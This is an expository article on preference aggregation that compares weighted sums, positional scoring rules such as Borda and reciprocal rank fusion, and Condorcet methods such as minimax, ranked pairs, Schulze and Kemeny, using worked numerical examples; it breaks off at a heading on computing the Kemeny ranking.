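# Weighted-sum and Condorcet methods for combining rankings, and how the choice changes the outcome

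## What does combining rankings involve?

Combining rankings, or preference aggregation, means turning several ordered lists of the same things into one. A funding committee does this when it merges five referees' rankings of the same proposals, and a statistical office does it when it ranks countries on health, income and schooling together. Two fields study the problem. Social choice theory asks how a group can reach a decision from its members' preferences, and its standard case is an election. Multi-criteria decision analysis deals with a single decision maker, often an organisation, who must compare sites, products or projects that do well in some respects and badly in others.

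Both fields use two old, competing approaches. A weighted sum gives each option a number on each list, multiplies the number by a weight and adds up the results; the option with the highest total comes first. A Condorcet method, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, compares the options two at a time and puts first any option that beats every other by a weighted majority. Each approach is easy to defend, yet the two can put different options first from the same lists.

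### Options, criteria and weights

An option is one of the things being ranked, such as a candidate, country, document or project. A criterion is the source of one ranking. It may be a measurement such as price, a judge's opinion, or another organisation's league table. A ranking must place any two options one above the other or tie them. It must also be transitive, meaning that if it places A above B and B above C, it places A above C. A profile is the full set of input rankings, one per criterion.

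Each criterion also has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts, and the weights sum to 1. With five criteria, equal weights are 0.2 each. A decision maker who cares most about the first criterion might use differential weights, such as 0.4 for the first and 0.15 for each of the others, although the meaning of a 0.4 weight depends on the method. Some decisions need only a winner, while others need a full overall ranking, as when a budget will cover the best four projects out of ten.

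### Criteria as voters

The theory of elections is much older than the theory of decisions with several criteria, and much of it carries over. In 1986 Arrow and Raynaud, in *Social Choice and Multicriterion Decision-Making*, studied the industrial problem of ordering many alternatives from best to worst when the criteria may conflict or have no common unit. They treated each criterion as a voter. Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny, in *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria Decision Aiding*, describe this step as little more than a change of words, with "candidate" in place of "action" and "voter" in place of "criterion". A buyer who ranks three cars on price, safety and comfort has the same kind of table as three committee members who each rank three applicants, so a theorem about the committee's table also holds for the buyer's.

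The likeness is formal, and Bouyssou and colleagues warn against crude transfers from one field to the other. The clearest example is anonymity, which requires that the result stay the same if two voters swap ballots. Few people would want a public election without it, but a buyer who cares more about safety than comfort does not want it, because it would treat the two criteria as interchangeable. Elections also close their lists of candidates, whereas a firm looking for a factory site may find another site halfway through the analysis. The firm therefore has more reason than an election official to ask how a method behaves when options are added or removed.

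A ballot contains only an order, whereas a criterion often comes with measurements. Sometimes an analyst can even establish how large a gain in safety makes up for a given rise in price. In other cases a criterion provides less information than a ballot would, because data may be missing or uncertain and indifference may not be transitive. For example, a buyer may be indifferent between prices of 100 and 101, between 101 and 102, and so on, but still prefer 100 to 120.

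The decision maker may also have some overall preferences before the analysis starts. Suppose a manager already knows that x and y are both better than z but is unsure which of the two is better. An analyst can use the known preferences to choose the weights, then apply the method to compare x and y. An electorate, by contrast, has no overall preference to consult before the votes are counted.

Voters can misreport their preferences. The Institut de France elected its members by a points method from 1796 to 1800, and *Precursors to Public Choice* (McLean, 2019) describes how voters learnt to put their favourites' most dangerous rivals at the bottom of their lists. When the rankings come from criteria such as price, there are no voters to do this, though the people who pick the criteria or assign the scores may have favourites too.

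### A running example

Suppose that an agency scores three projects, A, B and C, from 0 to 10 on five criteria, and that higher is better.

| Criterion | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 4 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 | A, B, C |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 3 | A, B, C |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 6 | B, C, A |
| 5 | 6 | 9 | 7 | B, C, A |
| Total | 35 | 38 | 25 | |

The five rankings in the last column make up the profile. A pairwise tally is a table built from the profile that shows, for each pair of options, the total weight of the criteria that rank one above the other. When the weights are equal, counting the criteria is enough, since each has a weight of 0.2.

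| Criteria that prefer the option on the left | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – |

A beats B by 3 to 2, or 0.6 to 0.4 in weights. A also beats C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0. Since A wins every pairwise contest, A is the Condorcet winner, and every Condorcet method puts it first. But B has the highest total score, so a weighted sum with equal weights puts B first. Roughly speaking, the methods disagree because the sum reflects the size of each lead, while the pairwise tally counts only which item leads.

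### Positions and scores

The agency's scores hold more information than its rankings do. Project B leads C by one point on criterion 2 and by five on criterion 3, but the ranking is A, B, C on both. These margins can affect the outcome. If the scores on criterion 1 were 8, 2 and 1 instead of 8, 7 and 4, the ranking on that criterion would still be A, B, C, so the profile and the pairwise tally would not change. But A would keep its 35 points while B would fall to 33, and the two methods would no longer disagree.

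Score information is useful only if the scores are comparable across criteria. Adding an 8 on criterion 1 to an 8 on criterion 4 assumes that a point is worth the same on both. If the agency had marked criteria 4 and 5 out of five instead of ten, the same judgements would have produced scores half as large on those two criteria, and A and B would have tied at 29.5, even though all five rankings would have stayed the same.

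Positions in a ranking give a little information about the distance between options, even without scores. A scoring rule is a weighted sum in which an option's numbers depend only on its position in each ranking. The best known is the Borda count, which spaces the points evenly. Bouyssou and colleagues compute it by adding up each option's ranks, so the lowest sum wins. In one of their examples, two voters rank four options c, a, b, d and a third ranks them a, b, d, c. The ranks of a add up to 5 and those of c to 6, so a wins. If the third voter moves c up, to a, c, b, d, the sum for c drops to 4 while the sum for a stays at 5, and c wins. Every voter still ranks a and c in the same order, but the third voter no longer puts b and d between them.

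With only two options, each ranking puts one ahead of the other, so majority voting and the Borda count always agree. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, simple majority is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single voter's change of mind break a tie.

With three or more options, no method is so clearly the right one. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed this in the early 1950s with a theorem about methods that combine individual rankings into an overall one. Such a method should accept every possible profile, always return a transitive ranking, place a above b whenever all the voters do, and have no dictator whose preferences always prevail. Arrow's fifth condition, independence, requires that the overall order of any two options depend only on how the individual rankings order those two, so the method cannot use scores or the options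 ranked between them. No method meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of voters.

The Borda count violates independence, as the example with a and c shows. Majority voting on each pair satisfies independence but does not guarantee a ranking, because the majorities can form a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The theorem does not apply to a weighted sum of measured scores, which uses more than rankings, but its user has to justify the units. Bouyssou and colleagues reject some critics' conclusion that the theorem dooms decision analysis with several criteria. In their reading, it means that methods for combining rankings must compromise between requirements that cannot all hold together, and some compromises are better than others.

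### Origins

Both approaches date from the Middle Ages. The Catalan philosopher and missionary Ramon Llull described elections by pairwise comparison in three texts, which Hägele and Pukelsheim's *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems* (2001) transcribes and translates. In what is probably the earliest, written between 1274 and 1283, the members of a church chapter compare all 120 pairs of sixteen candidates, mark a dot for the winner of each pair, and elect the person with the most dots. The German churchman Nicholas of Cusa, or Cusanus, preferred points. In his 1433–34 plan for electing the king of the Holy Roman Empire, each elector gives the least suitable of ten candidates 1 point, the next 2, and so on up to 10 for the best, and the highest total wins. *The Church, the Councils, & Reform* (Christianson, Izbicki and Bellitto, 2008) prints the plan in Latin and English. The only known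 copy of Llull's text of 1299 comes from Cusanus's own library, and McLean, Lorrey and Colomer, in *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*, believe that Cusanus rejected Llull's method deliberately. As far as historians know, both ideas were then forgotten until 1770, when the military engineer Jean-Charles de Borda presented the points method to the French Royal Academy of Sciences. Condorcet, the academy's permanent secretary, was an enemy of Borda and, according to McLean, had the paper printed in 1784 in order to rebut it in his 1785 book, the *Essai*. Condorcet made his sharpest objection in 1788, using an example with 81 voters and three candidates. Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, but Paul has 109 points to Peter's 101. Condorcet complained that the points method lets votes about Jack settle the order of Peter and Paul, and so is "bound to lead to error".

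Llull and Cusanus also had different ideas of what a vote is. As McLean and colleagues read them, Llull's electors are fallible judges of a fact, the will of God, and voting combines their imperfect judgements into a more reliable one. Cusanus's electors are princes with territories to look after, and the count is meant to balance their interests. Criteria can resemble either kind of elector. Several doctors who rank the same patients by urgency are all trying to estimate one thing, and some may be wrong. Price and safety measure different things, so an overall ranking of cars cannot be correct in the way Llull believed one candidate was truly the worthiest.

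## How does a weighted sum produce an overall ranking?

A weighted sum gives option a the total

S(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a)

where n is the number of criteria, wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and vᵢ(a) is the number that a receives on that criterion. Sorting the options by S, highest first, gives the overall ranking. In the running example, with equal weights of 0.2, project A's total is 0.2 × (8 + 7 + 9 + 5 + 6) = 7.0, against 7.6 for B and 5.0 for C. With weights of 0.4 for the first criterion and 0.15 for each of the others, the totals are 7.25, 7.45 and 4.75, so B still leads but by less. Equal weights only divide the plain sums of 35, 38 and 25 by five, so the plain sums give the same order.

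In the formula, v can be a measured score, usually after some rescaling, or a number of points that depends only on the option's position. It can also be the reciprocal of the position (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third), which information retrieval researchers use to merge search results. The same table can have different winners depending on v.

### Scores and their scales

If B's score on criterion 3 falls from 8 to 4, all five rankings stay the same, but B's sum drops to 34 and A wins with 35.

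With equal weights, one more point on any criterion raises the total by the same amount, however high the score already is. *Step 6*, a set of training slides on country indices (Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna, 2019), gives the example of a country that scores 10 for food, 8.6 for water and 1.4 for sanitation. One more point for either water or sanitation raises the average from 6.7 to 7.0. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, rises from 4.9 to 5.1 if the point goes to water and to 5.9 if it goes to sanitation. The geometric mean also fits the formula, with a different v, because its logarithm is the average of the logarithms of the scores.

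When criteria come in different units, such as prices in euros and lifetimes in years, analysts first normalise the scores, converting them to a common scale. They begin by reversing the scores on any criterion where lower is better, such as price. Min-max normalisation then replaces a score x with (x − min) / (max − min), where min and max are the lowest and highest scores on that criterion, so the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. The z-score is (x − mean) / standard deviation, which gives every criterion a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. According to the European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards*, min-max is a common choice, often with a range of 0 to 100.

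Normalisation can change the winner. In the running example, A won on the plain sums when B's score on criterion 3 was lowered to 4.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 35 | 34 | 20 + 5 = 25 |
| Min-max | 3.00 | 3.42 | 0.67 |
| z-scores | 1.46 | 2.56 | −4.02 |

B wins after either normalisation. In the plain sum, A's five-point lead over B on criterion 3 counts for more than B's three-point lead on criterion 4. Min-max divides the first lead by a range of six points and the second by a range of three, so they become 0.83 and 1. If the agency designed its scales so that a point means the same on every criterion, it should leave the scores as they are, because normalising them would make a point worth different amounts on different criteria. If the criteria came in different units, the plain sum would be meaningless.

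Outliers cause trouble for both min-max and z-scores. If five countries score 10, 11, 12, 13 and 100 on a criterion, min-max turns the first four scores into numbers between 0 and 0.033, so the criterion barely separates those four countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns that min-max can also do the opposite, stretching a criterion on which everyone scores about the same and so giving small differences a large effect. With z-scores, criteria that have extreme values count for more. The European Commission advises looking for outliers before normalising and, where necessary, replacing them with the next highest or lowest value. Replacing them is not always sensible. Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna give the example of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the financial system. One of its indicators, the cost of insuring government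 debt against default, had an average of 574 and a maximum of 12,447, and the extreme values were what the board wanted to see. Both procedures also depend on which options are in the table, so adding an option can change the normalised scores of all the others.

### Points for positions

The OECD lists ranking as the simplest normalisation method. Outliers don't affect it, but it discards information about levels. The Borda count uses ranks, giving 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place. In the running example, A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2. B gets 7 points whether its score on criterion 3 is 8 or 4.

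Other scoring rules use other points. Multiplying all the points by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes the order. For example, 4, 3, 2, 1 is the same rule as 8, 6, 4, 2 or 5, 4, 3, 2 (Kondratev, Ianovski and Nesterov, 2019, *How should we score athletes and candidates*). So we can fix first place at 1 and last place at 0, as Viappiani (2018) does in *Positional Scoring Rules with Uncertain Weights*, which leaves m − 2 numbers to choose for m options.

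With three options, if first place is worth 1 and last place 0, the only weight left to choose is s, the value of second place. In the running example, A has three first places and two last places, so its total is 3. B has two first places and three second places, for a total of 2 + 3s, and C's total is 2s. B beats A exactly when s is greater than 1/3. The Borda count uses s = 1/2, so B wins. Plurality voting counts only first places, so s = 0 and A wins by 3 to 2. The five rankings do not determine which value of s is right.

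Changing the points given for each position can change the winner. In 2010, Formula One gave 25 points for a win, then 18, 15, 12 and so on, and Sebastian Vettel won the championship ahead of Fernando Alonso. Llamazares and Peña (2013), in *Aggregating preferences rankings with variable weights*, recalculated the season with the points of the motorcycle world championship (25, 20, 16, 13 and so on), and Alonso came first. Saari (2008), in *Mathematics and Voting*, gives an example in which any of three candidates can win, depending on the points for second place. Three voters rank them X, Y, Z, two rank them X, Z, Y, two rank them Y, Z, X, and four rank them Z, Y, X. If first place earns 1 point, second place s points and third place 0, the totals are 5 for X, 2 + 7s for Y and 4 + 4s for Z. X wins if s is below 1/4, Z wins if it is between 1/4 and 2/3, and Y wins if it is above 2/3.

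Saari proved that one profile of n options can produce up to (n − 1) × (n − 1)! different rankings without ties as the points vary, which is 4 for three options and more than three million for ten. For close three-candidate elections with many voters, Saari and Tataru put the probability that the points affect the ranking at 0.69. They assumed that all six possible rankings are equally common on average, so the figure does not apply to an election with a clear favourite.

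Some comparisons come out the same whatever the points. If one option comes first at least as often as another, comes in the top two at least as often, and so on down the list, the other cannot overtake it under any points that never increase from first place to last. In the running example, A has 3 first places and 3 places in the top two, B has 2 and 5, and C has 0 and 2. C therefore cannot overtake A or B, but the order of A and B depends on the points. An option that no rival beats on this test may still be unable to win. In one of Viappiani's examples, 12 voters rank three options. P comes first four times and second three times, Q comes first six times and never second, and R comes first twice and second nine times. P beats Q only if s is above 2/3 and beats R only if s is below 1/3, so P never wins.

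### Reciprocal rank fusion

The best-known use of reciprocals is in search engines. In *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009) merged the results of several search systems. They scored each document by adding up 1/(k + position) over all the lists, with k fixed at 60 in a pilot study.

In the running example, reciprocal rank fusion with k = 60 gives A 3/61 + 2/63 = 0.0809 and B 3/62 + 2/61 = 0.0812, so B wins narrowly. With k = 0, A gets 3 + 2/3 = 3.67 and B gets 3/2 + 2 = 3.5, so A wins. The two tie at k = 1. The method is a scoring rule because it uses only positions. If first place is rescaled to 1 and third place to 0, second place is worth (k + 1) / (2(k + 2)), which is 1/4 at k = 0, 1/3 at k = 1 and 0.492 at k = 60. On a list of three options, the usual k = 60 is therefore almost the same as the Borda count,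 which gives second place 1/2.

On a long list, reciprocal rank fusion with k = 60 makes the score gap between 1st and 2nd place about seven times the gap between 100th and 101st, whereas the Borda count makes all gaps equal. Cormack and colleagues wanted high positions to matter most without making low positions worthless. They added k to limit the effect of one unusual system ranking a poor document first. A single first place is worth as much as ten tenth places when k = 0, but less than two tenth places when k = 60.

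The exact value of k hardly mattered in their pilot, which combined 30 versions of a search engine. Mean average precision, which is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top, was 0.2072 at k = 0, 0.2123 at k = 10, 0.2145 at k = 60 and 0.2142 at k = 100. This is good evidence that 60 is a reasonable default for merging long lists of documents, but it is not much help to a committee choosing among three projects, where k = 0 and k = 2 can give different winners.

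### The case for particular points

In 1990 Cook and Kress tried to avoid choosing points. They rated each candidate with the points that favoured it most, provided that higher places earned at least as much as lower ones and no candidate's total exceeded 1. Several candidates often tie at 1. In the running example, if only the first two places earn points, A reaches 1 with 1/3 of a point for first place and 0 for second, while B reaches 1 with 1/5 for each. To break such ties, Cook and Kress widened the gaps in points between successive places as far as the limit on totals allowed.

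This brought back the problem they had set out to avoid. Llamazares and Peña explain that, for a large class of gaps, the procedure amounts to a single scoring rule for everyone, so candidates no longer get their own most favourable points. The user still has to decide how the gaps compare. Equal gaps give 2, 1 and 0 points, which is the Borda count, and B wins. If the gap between second and third place is half the gap between first and second, the points are 3, 1 and 0, and A and B tie on 9.

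Some later methods still gave each candidate its own point values and ran into other difficulties. Llamazares and Peña (2008), in *Preference aggregation and DEA*, tested one in which the point values that most favour each candidate also help to score its rivals. X had seven first places and one second place, Y had four and seven, and a third candidate had three and six. Y won by 0.850 to 0.823. When the third candidate lost its three first places to a newcomer, X won by 0.882 to 0.757, although X and Y had the same places as before. Y could also lose by gaining second places from the third candidate. A scoring rule has neither defect as long as its points stay the same.

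Another approach is to let an optimisation program choose one list of points for all the candidates. Llamazares (2024), in *Ranking voting systems and surrogate weights*, found that such programs can have several equally good solutions with different winners, so the result may depend on which solution the software returns. Llamazares prefers the centroid, the average of the extreme cases among all lists of points that never increase from first place to last. For three places the extreme cases are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and their average is (11/18, 5/18, 2/18). The argument is that someone who knows only that higher places deserve more points should choose the middle of the possibilities. That is reasonable, but the centroid depends on which lists are allowed, and it changes if, for example, the gaps between places must also shrink down the list.

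Kondratev and colleagues instead derive the points from two conditions. Removing an option that comes last on every criterion should not change the order of the others, and neither should removing one that comes first on every criterion. To meet both conditions, the gap in points between adjacent places must be a fixed multiple p of the gap below it. The points, from last place upwards, are then 0, 1, 1 + p, 1 + p + p² and so on. At p = 1 this is the Borda count. As p grows, the rule approaches an Olympic medal table, in which first places count before everything else. As p falls towards 0, it approaches a rule that favours the option with the fewest last places.

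The two conditions do not settle the running example, where A wins if p is above 2 and B wins if it is below. A further condition does settle it, which is that the winner should not win again if every voter's ranking is reversed. Kondratev and colleagues retell a story about a department whose chair misread the ballots as running from worst to best. After the recount, the candidate just judged the worst also came out as the best. The Borda count is the only scoring rule that prevents this and also meets at least one of the two removal conditions.

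Sports organisers may have reason to want a larger p. In the 1999 motorcycle season, Emilio Alzamora won the 125cc title by 227 points to 226 without winning a race, while the runner-up, Marco Melandri, won five. Bernie Ecclestone, then head of Formula One, thought such a result unacceptable and proposed medals instead of points. But under a medal system, once a driver has won more than half the season's races, the remaining races can't change who wins the title.

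Where measurements exist, we can derive the points from them. Kondratev and colleagues show that, if all the athletes' results come from the same distribution, the best points for a position are the average performance of those who finished there. For the men's 100 metres in the 2015 Diamond League, this gives 100, 73, 59, 49, 42, 27, 11 and 0 for the eight places. In the running example, the average scores for first, second and third place are 8.2, 6.8 and 4.6. Using them as points gives totals of 33.8, 36.8 and 27.4, close to the actual 35, 38 and 25. Assuming a common distribution is a strong assumption, since it treats all options as equally good in advance, but the spacing between the points comes from data.

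| Points for 1st, 2nd, 3rd | s | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality: 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | A |
| Reciprocals, k = 0: 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 0.25 | 3.67 | 3.50 | 2.00 | A |
| Centroid: 11, 5, 2 | 0.33 | 37 | 37 | 16 | A and B tie |
| Reciprocals, k = 60 | 0.49 | 0.0809 | 0.0812 | 0.0799 | B |
| Borda: 2, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| Average scores: 8.2, 6.8, 4.6 | 0.61 | 33.8 | 36.8 | 27.4 | B |

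When only rankings are available, the Borda count is the best justified choice of points because its even spacing treats the top and bottom of a list alike. The real gaps between places may still be uneven, and someone who knows that the difference between first and second place matters most has a good reason to use other points.

### One pass or several

The obvious way to get a full ranking from a scoring rule is to sort the options once by their total points. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters, 2022) compares this with two other methods. The first puts the option with the highest total in first place, deletes it from every input ranking, recalculates the points and repeats. The second removes the option with the lowest total each time and fills the overall ranking from the bottom. With plurality points, the second method is instant-runoff voting, also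 known as the single transferable vote.

In one example, three voters rank a, b, c, two rank b, c, a, and two rank c, b, a. Plurality scoring gives one point for each first place, so a single pass puts a first with 3 points and leaves b and c tied on 2. If a is placed first and removed, b beats c by 5 to 2, and the ranking is a, b, c. Removing the lowest scorer instead requires breaking the tie between b and c. Whichever survives beats a by 4 to 3, so a comes second.

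Boehmer and colleagues then simulated 10,000 profiles for each setting, each with 100 rankings of ten options. The rankings were random variations on a central one, from nearly identical to completely random. They measured the difference between two overall rankings as the share of pairs of options placed in opposite orders. With plurality points, a single pass and removing the lowest gave similar results, while removing the highest gave quite different ones. The reason was clearest when the input rankings were much alike. Most options then had no first places, so a random tie-break decided much of the order. Removing the highest avoided this because the next option inherited the first places. In another simulation, voters and options had random positions on a line, and voters preferred nearby options. With plurality points, removing the highest differed from each of the other two procedures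 on about 40% of pairs, compared with 50% expected for two random rankings.

With Borda points, the three procedures gave similar rankings. All were close to the Kemeny ranking, the one that agrees with the most pairwise preferences, and the average difference never rose much above 10% of pairs. Removing the lowest-scoring option agreed best with the Kemeny ranking near the top, and removing the highest-scoring option agreed best near the bottom. Boehmer and colleagues therefore suggest removing the lowest to find the best options and removing the highest to avoid the worst. This advice assumes that the Kemeny ranking is the right standard, and it rests on simulated data.

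Small average differences can still change the winner. In the running example, scoring once with Borda points gives B, A, C, and so does repeatedly removing the highest option and rescoring the rest. Removing the lowest instead eliminates C, after which A beats B by 3 to 2, and the ranking is A, B, C. Repeatedly removing the option with the fewest Borda points, known as Baldwin's method, always puts the Condorcet winner first when there is one. An option's Borda points equal the number of times it beats a rival, counted over all the criteria, which is its row total in the pairwise tally. A Condorcet winner wins more than half of each of its contests, so its points are always above average and it is never removed.

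## How does a Condorcet method produce an overall ranking?

For each pair of options, a Condorcet method uses the pairwise tally to find the winner, then builds the overall ranking from those wins.

### From the tally to an order

In the running example, with weights of 0.4 for the first criterion and 0.15 for each of the others, A has a total weight of 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.7 against B, and B has the remaining 0.3. A also has 0.7 against C, and B has 1 against C. The margin is the difference between the two sides' weights, so A's margin over B is 0.4. The majority relation keeps only the winner of each pair, so here A beats B, A beats C and B beats C.

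If no pair ties and the majorities contain no cycle, the majority relation is already a full order. One option beats all the others, a second beats all but the first, and so on, so we can sort the options by number of wins. *On consensual social ranking* (Bisdorff, 2021) gives an example with 25 rankings of five options: 8 are acbed, 7 ebcda, 4 dcbea, 4 bdeca and 2 cdbea. Option c wins four pairwise contests, b three, e two, d one and a none, so the order is c, b, e, d, a. Option a has the most first places, but the other 17 rankings all put it last, so it loses every contest by 17 to 8. Bisdorff applied six Condorcet methods to these rankings and got the same order each time. The Borda count puts b first, although c beats b by 14 to 11.

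### Condorcet's cycle

Condorcet methods give different rankings only when the majorities form a cycle or some pairs tie. Condorcet's example of a cycle has 60 equally weighted rankings of three options.

| Number of rankings | Order |
|---|---|
| 23 | a, b, c |
| 17 | b, c, a |
| 2 | b, a, c |
| 10 | c, a, b |
| 8 | c, b, a |

Of the 60 rankings, 33 place a above b, 42 place b above c and 35 place c above a, so the majorities form a cycle with margins of 6, 24 and 10. Each of the 60 individual rankings is transitive, so none agrees with all three majorities, which are made up of different sets of rankings. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, suggests thinking of the options as policies against crime: hiring more police, lengthening prison sentences, and training ex-convicts. Whichever policy comes first, a majority prefers another one. Any full ranking must overrule at least one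 majority, and Condorcet methods differ in how they choose which one.

Copeland's method scores each option by its wins minus its losses. Here every option has one win and one loss, so all three tie. The method counts a majority of 42 to 18 the same as one of 33 to 27, so it cannot break the cycle.

Minimax chooses the option whose worst defeat is smallest. Option a loses to c by 10, b loses to a by 6, and c loses to b by 24, so b wins. Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, point out that this option needs the fewest extra rankings to become a Condorcet winner. Seven more rankings with b on top would turn b's defeat by a into a win by 34 to 33. Option a would need 11 and c would need 25.

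Minimax is designed to find a winner and is less good at ranking the other options. Sorting the options once by worst defeat gives b, a, c, even though 35 of the 60 rankings place c above a. A better procedure, which Bisdorff describes as Kohler's rule, is to place the winner, remove it from the tally and repeat. With b removed, c beats a, so the order is b, c, a.

Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. It accepts b over c (24) and then c over a (10). Together these place b above a, so the method rejects the last majority, a over b (6). The order is again b, c, a.

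The Schulze method also counts indirect wins. If b beats c and c beats a, there is a path from b to a. The strength of a path is the smallest margin along it. For each pair of options, the method finds the strongest path in each direction and ranks the option with the stronger path higher. The only path from a to b is the direct one, with strength 6. The path from b to a through c has strength 10, the smaller of 24 and 10, so b ranks above a. The path from b to c has strength 24 and the strongest path back has 6, while the path from c to a has strength 10 and the strongest path back has 6, so the ranking is again b, c, a. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) shows that an option that ties some contests and loses none is always among the Schulze winners, because no path with positive strength leads to it.

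Kemeny's method compares whole orders. For each possible order, it counts the votes that agree with the order on each pair, then adds these counts to get the order's support.

| Order | Support |
|---|---|
| b, c, a | 42 + 35 + 27 = 104 |
| a, b, c | 33 + 42 + 25 = 100 |
| b, a, c | 27 + 25 + 42 = 94 |
| c, a, b | 35 + 33 + 18 = 86 |
| c, b, a | 18 + 27 + 35 = 80 |
| a, c, b | 25 + 18 + 33 = 76 |

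The order b, c, a wins by 104 to 100. The two orders disagree on two majorities, c over a (a margin of 10) and a over b (a margin of 6), and the difference between those margins is the gap of 4. Young shows that, in any cycle of three options, dropping the smallest majority gives the order with the most support. Condorcet recommended the same in 1785, though historians have never agreed on what he meant for four or more options.

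The mathematician John Kemeny reached the method differently in 1959. He defined the distance between two rankings as the number of pairs they order differently, and looked for the ranking closest to all the inputs. He did not choose between the median, which has the smallest total distance, and the mean, which has the smallest total of squared distances. Young argues for the median with an example of 41 rankings: 21 abc, 5 bca, 4 cab and 11 cba. More than half of them put a first, and the median is a, b, c. The mean is b, a, c, because squaring gives extra influence to the 11 rankings furthest from the majority view. The median is also the ranking with the most support, and Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, defends it as the statistically most likely ranking when there is a correct one to find.

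### Three options: a narrower choice

Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny all choose b from Condorcet's rankings. According to *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024), these four methods and several less familiar ones always choose the same winners when there are three options. Copeland's method is an exception because it leaves every three-way cycle as a tie.

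Brandt and colleagues also give a reason to prefer this shared solution, based on the no-show paradox, in which a voter gets a worse winner by voting than by staying home. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet method can produce the paradox when there are at least four options and enough voters. With three options, minimax avoids it, and Brandt and colleagues proved that any other Condorcet method that avoids it must choose among the minimax winners, as long as duplicating every ranking leaves the result unchanged.

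For example, suppose a method chose c from Condorcet's 60 rankings. If we add 23 voters who rank the options c, b, a, then c should still win, because they all rank it first. But b now beats c by 42 to 41 and a by 50 to 33, so b is the Condorcet winner and has to win. The method therefore cannot choose c without running into the paradox.

Now suppose the method chose a in the original profile. Duplicating every ranking doubles the margins to 12 for a over b, 48 for b over c and 20 for c over a. Adding 15 voters who rank c, a, b then changes these margins to 27, 33 and 35. The argument that ruled out c in the original profile now rules out both a and c, so b wins. Those 15 voters rank b last, and without them a would have won. This rules out a in the original profile as well, so the method must choose b there.

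Holliday and Pacuit reach the same conclusion from different conditions. One is that adding a voter who ranks the winner first should not make the winner lose. Another is that adding a losing option should not take victory away from an option that beats it head to head. How much weight this argument deserves depends on the setting. Abstention is possible in an election but not when the rankings come from criteria such as price and safety. However, if a method violates the first condition, an analyst who adds a criterion that ranks the winner first can still make it lose.

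For three options, the choice between these methods depends on how they handle ties, and the easiest to explain may be the best. Brandt and colleagues recommend, among others, a rule that Edward Nanson described in 1883. It keeps the options whose Borda points exceed the number of rankings and holds a runoff between them. In Condorcet's example, b has 69 points, a has 58 and c has 53, so only b exceeds the required 60. In the running example with equal weights, A and B both exceed the required 5, and A wins the runoff by 3 to 2.

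### Four or more options

With four options, the methods can disagree, and minimax can give bad results. Suppose 15 rankings consist of three each of abcd, bcad and cabd, and two each of dabc, dbca and dcab. Nine of the 15 put d last, and d loses to each rival by 9 to 6. But a, b and c beat one another in a cycle by 10 to 5. Minimax chooses d because its worst defeat is by 3, while each of the others has a defeat by 5. If we reverse all the rankings, d beats every other option and minimax chooses it again, so d comes out as both the best and the worst option.

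Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, presents the method as a small change to minimax that removes such faults. The method puts d last in the example, because no path of majorities leads from d to any other option. Schulze cites simulations in which the two methods agreed in almost 99% of cases, so the fault is rare, at least on random data. The method is quick to compute, since the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of options. The software project Debian adopted it in 2003, by 144 votes to 16. By Schulze's count, more than 200 organisations with over four million members in total were using it by October 2026.

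Ranked pairs and Kemeny also put d last here, but the three methods can disagree. Suppose the margins between four options are b over c by 14, a over c by 12, d over a by 10, c over d by 8, a over b by 6 and b over d by 4. (Bernard Debord proved in 1987 that every table of even margins can come from some set of rankings.) The majorities contain a cycle of all four options, and each method chooses a different winner.

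| Method | What it discards | Condorcet's 60 rankings | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | the size of every majority | a, b and c tie | a and b tie, then c and d tie |
| Minimax, repeated | all defeats except each option's worst | b, c, a | b, d, a, c |
| Ranked pairs | majorities that conflict with larger ones | b, c, a | d, a, b, c |
| Schulze | majorities weaker than a path the other way | b, c, a | b, d, a, c |
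| Kemeny | the majorities with the smallest total margin | b, c, a | a, b, c, d |

Kemeny puts a first and d last, which overrules only the majority for d over a, with a margin of 10. Ranked pairs accepts d over a before it considers c over d, because 10 is larger than 8, and must then reject both c over d and b over d. Those two margins total 12, but ranked pairs does not add margins. Under Schulze, b wins because its only defeat, by a, has a margin of 6, while the path from b through c and d back to a has a strength of 8.

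Bisdorff classifies methods by how much of the tally they use, which helps explain why their results differ. Copeland's method uses only the winner of each pair. Ranked pairs, Schulze and Kohler's version of minimax also use which margins are larger than others. Kemeny uses the actual sizes of the margins, because it adds them up. If the weights are only rough judgements of importance, they may not be precise enough to support the claim that 8 + 4 outweighs 10, although the claim that 10 outweighs 8 could be just as fragile. Kemeny has the clearer aim for a full ranking, since it defines exactly what the order is meant to maximise. Schulze and ranked pairs are much easier to compute than Kemeny for choosing a single winner from a long list.

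### Computing the Kemeny ranking

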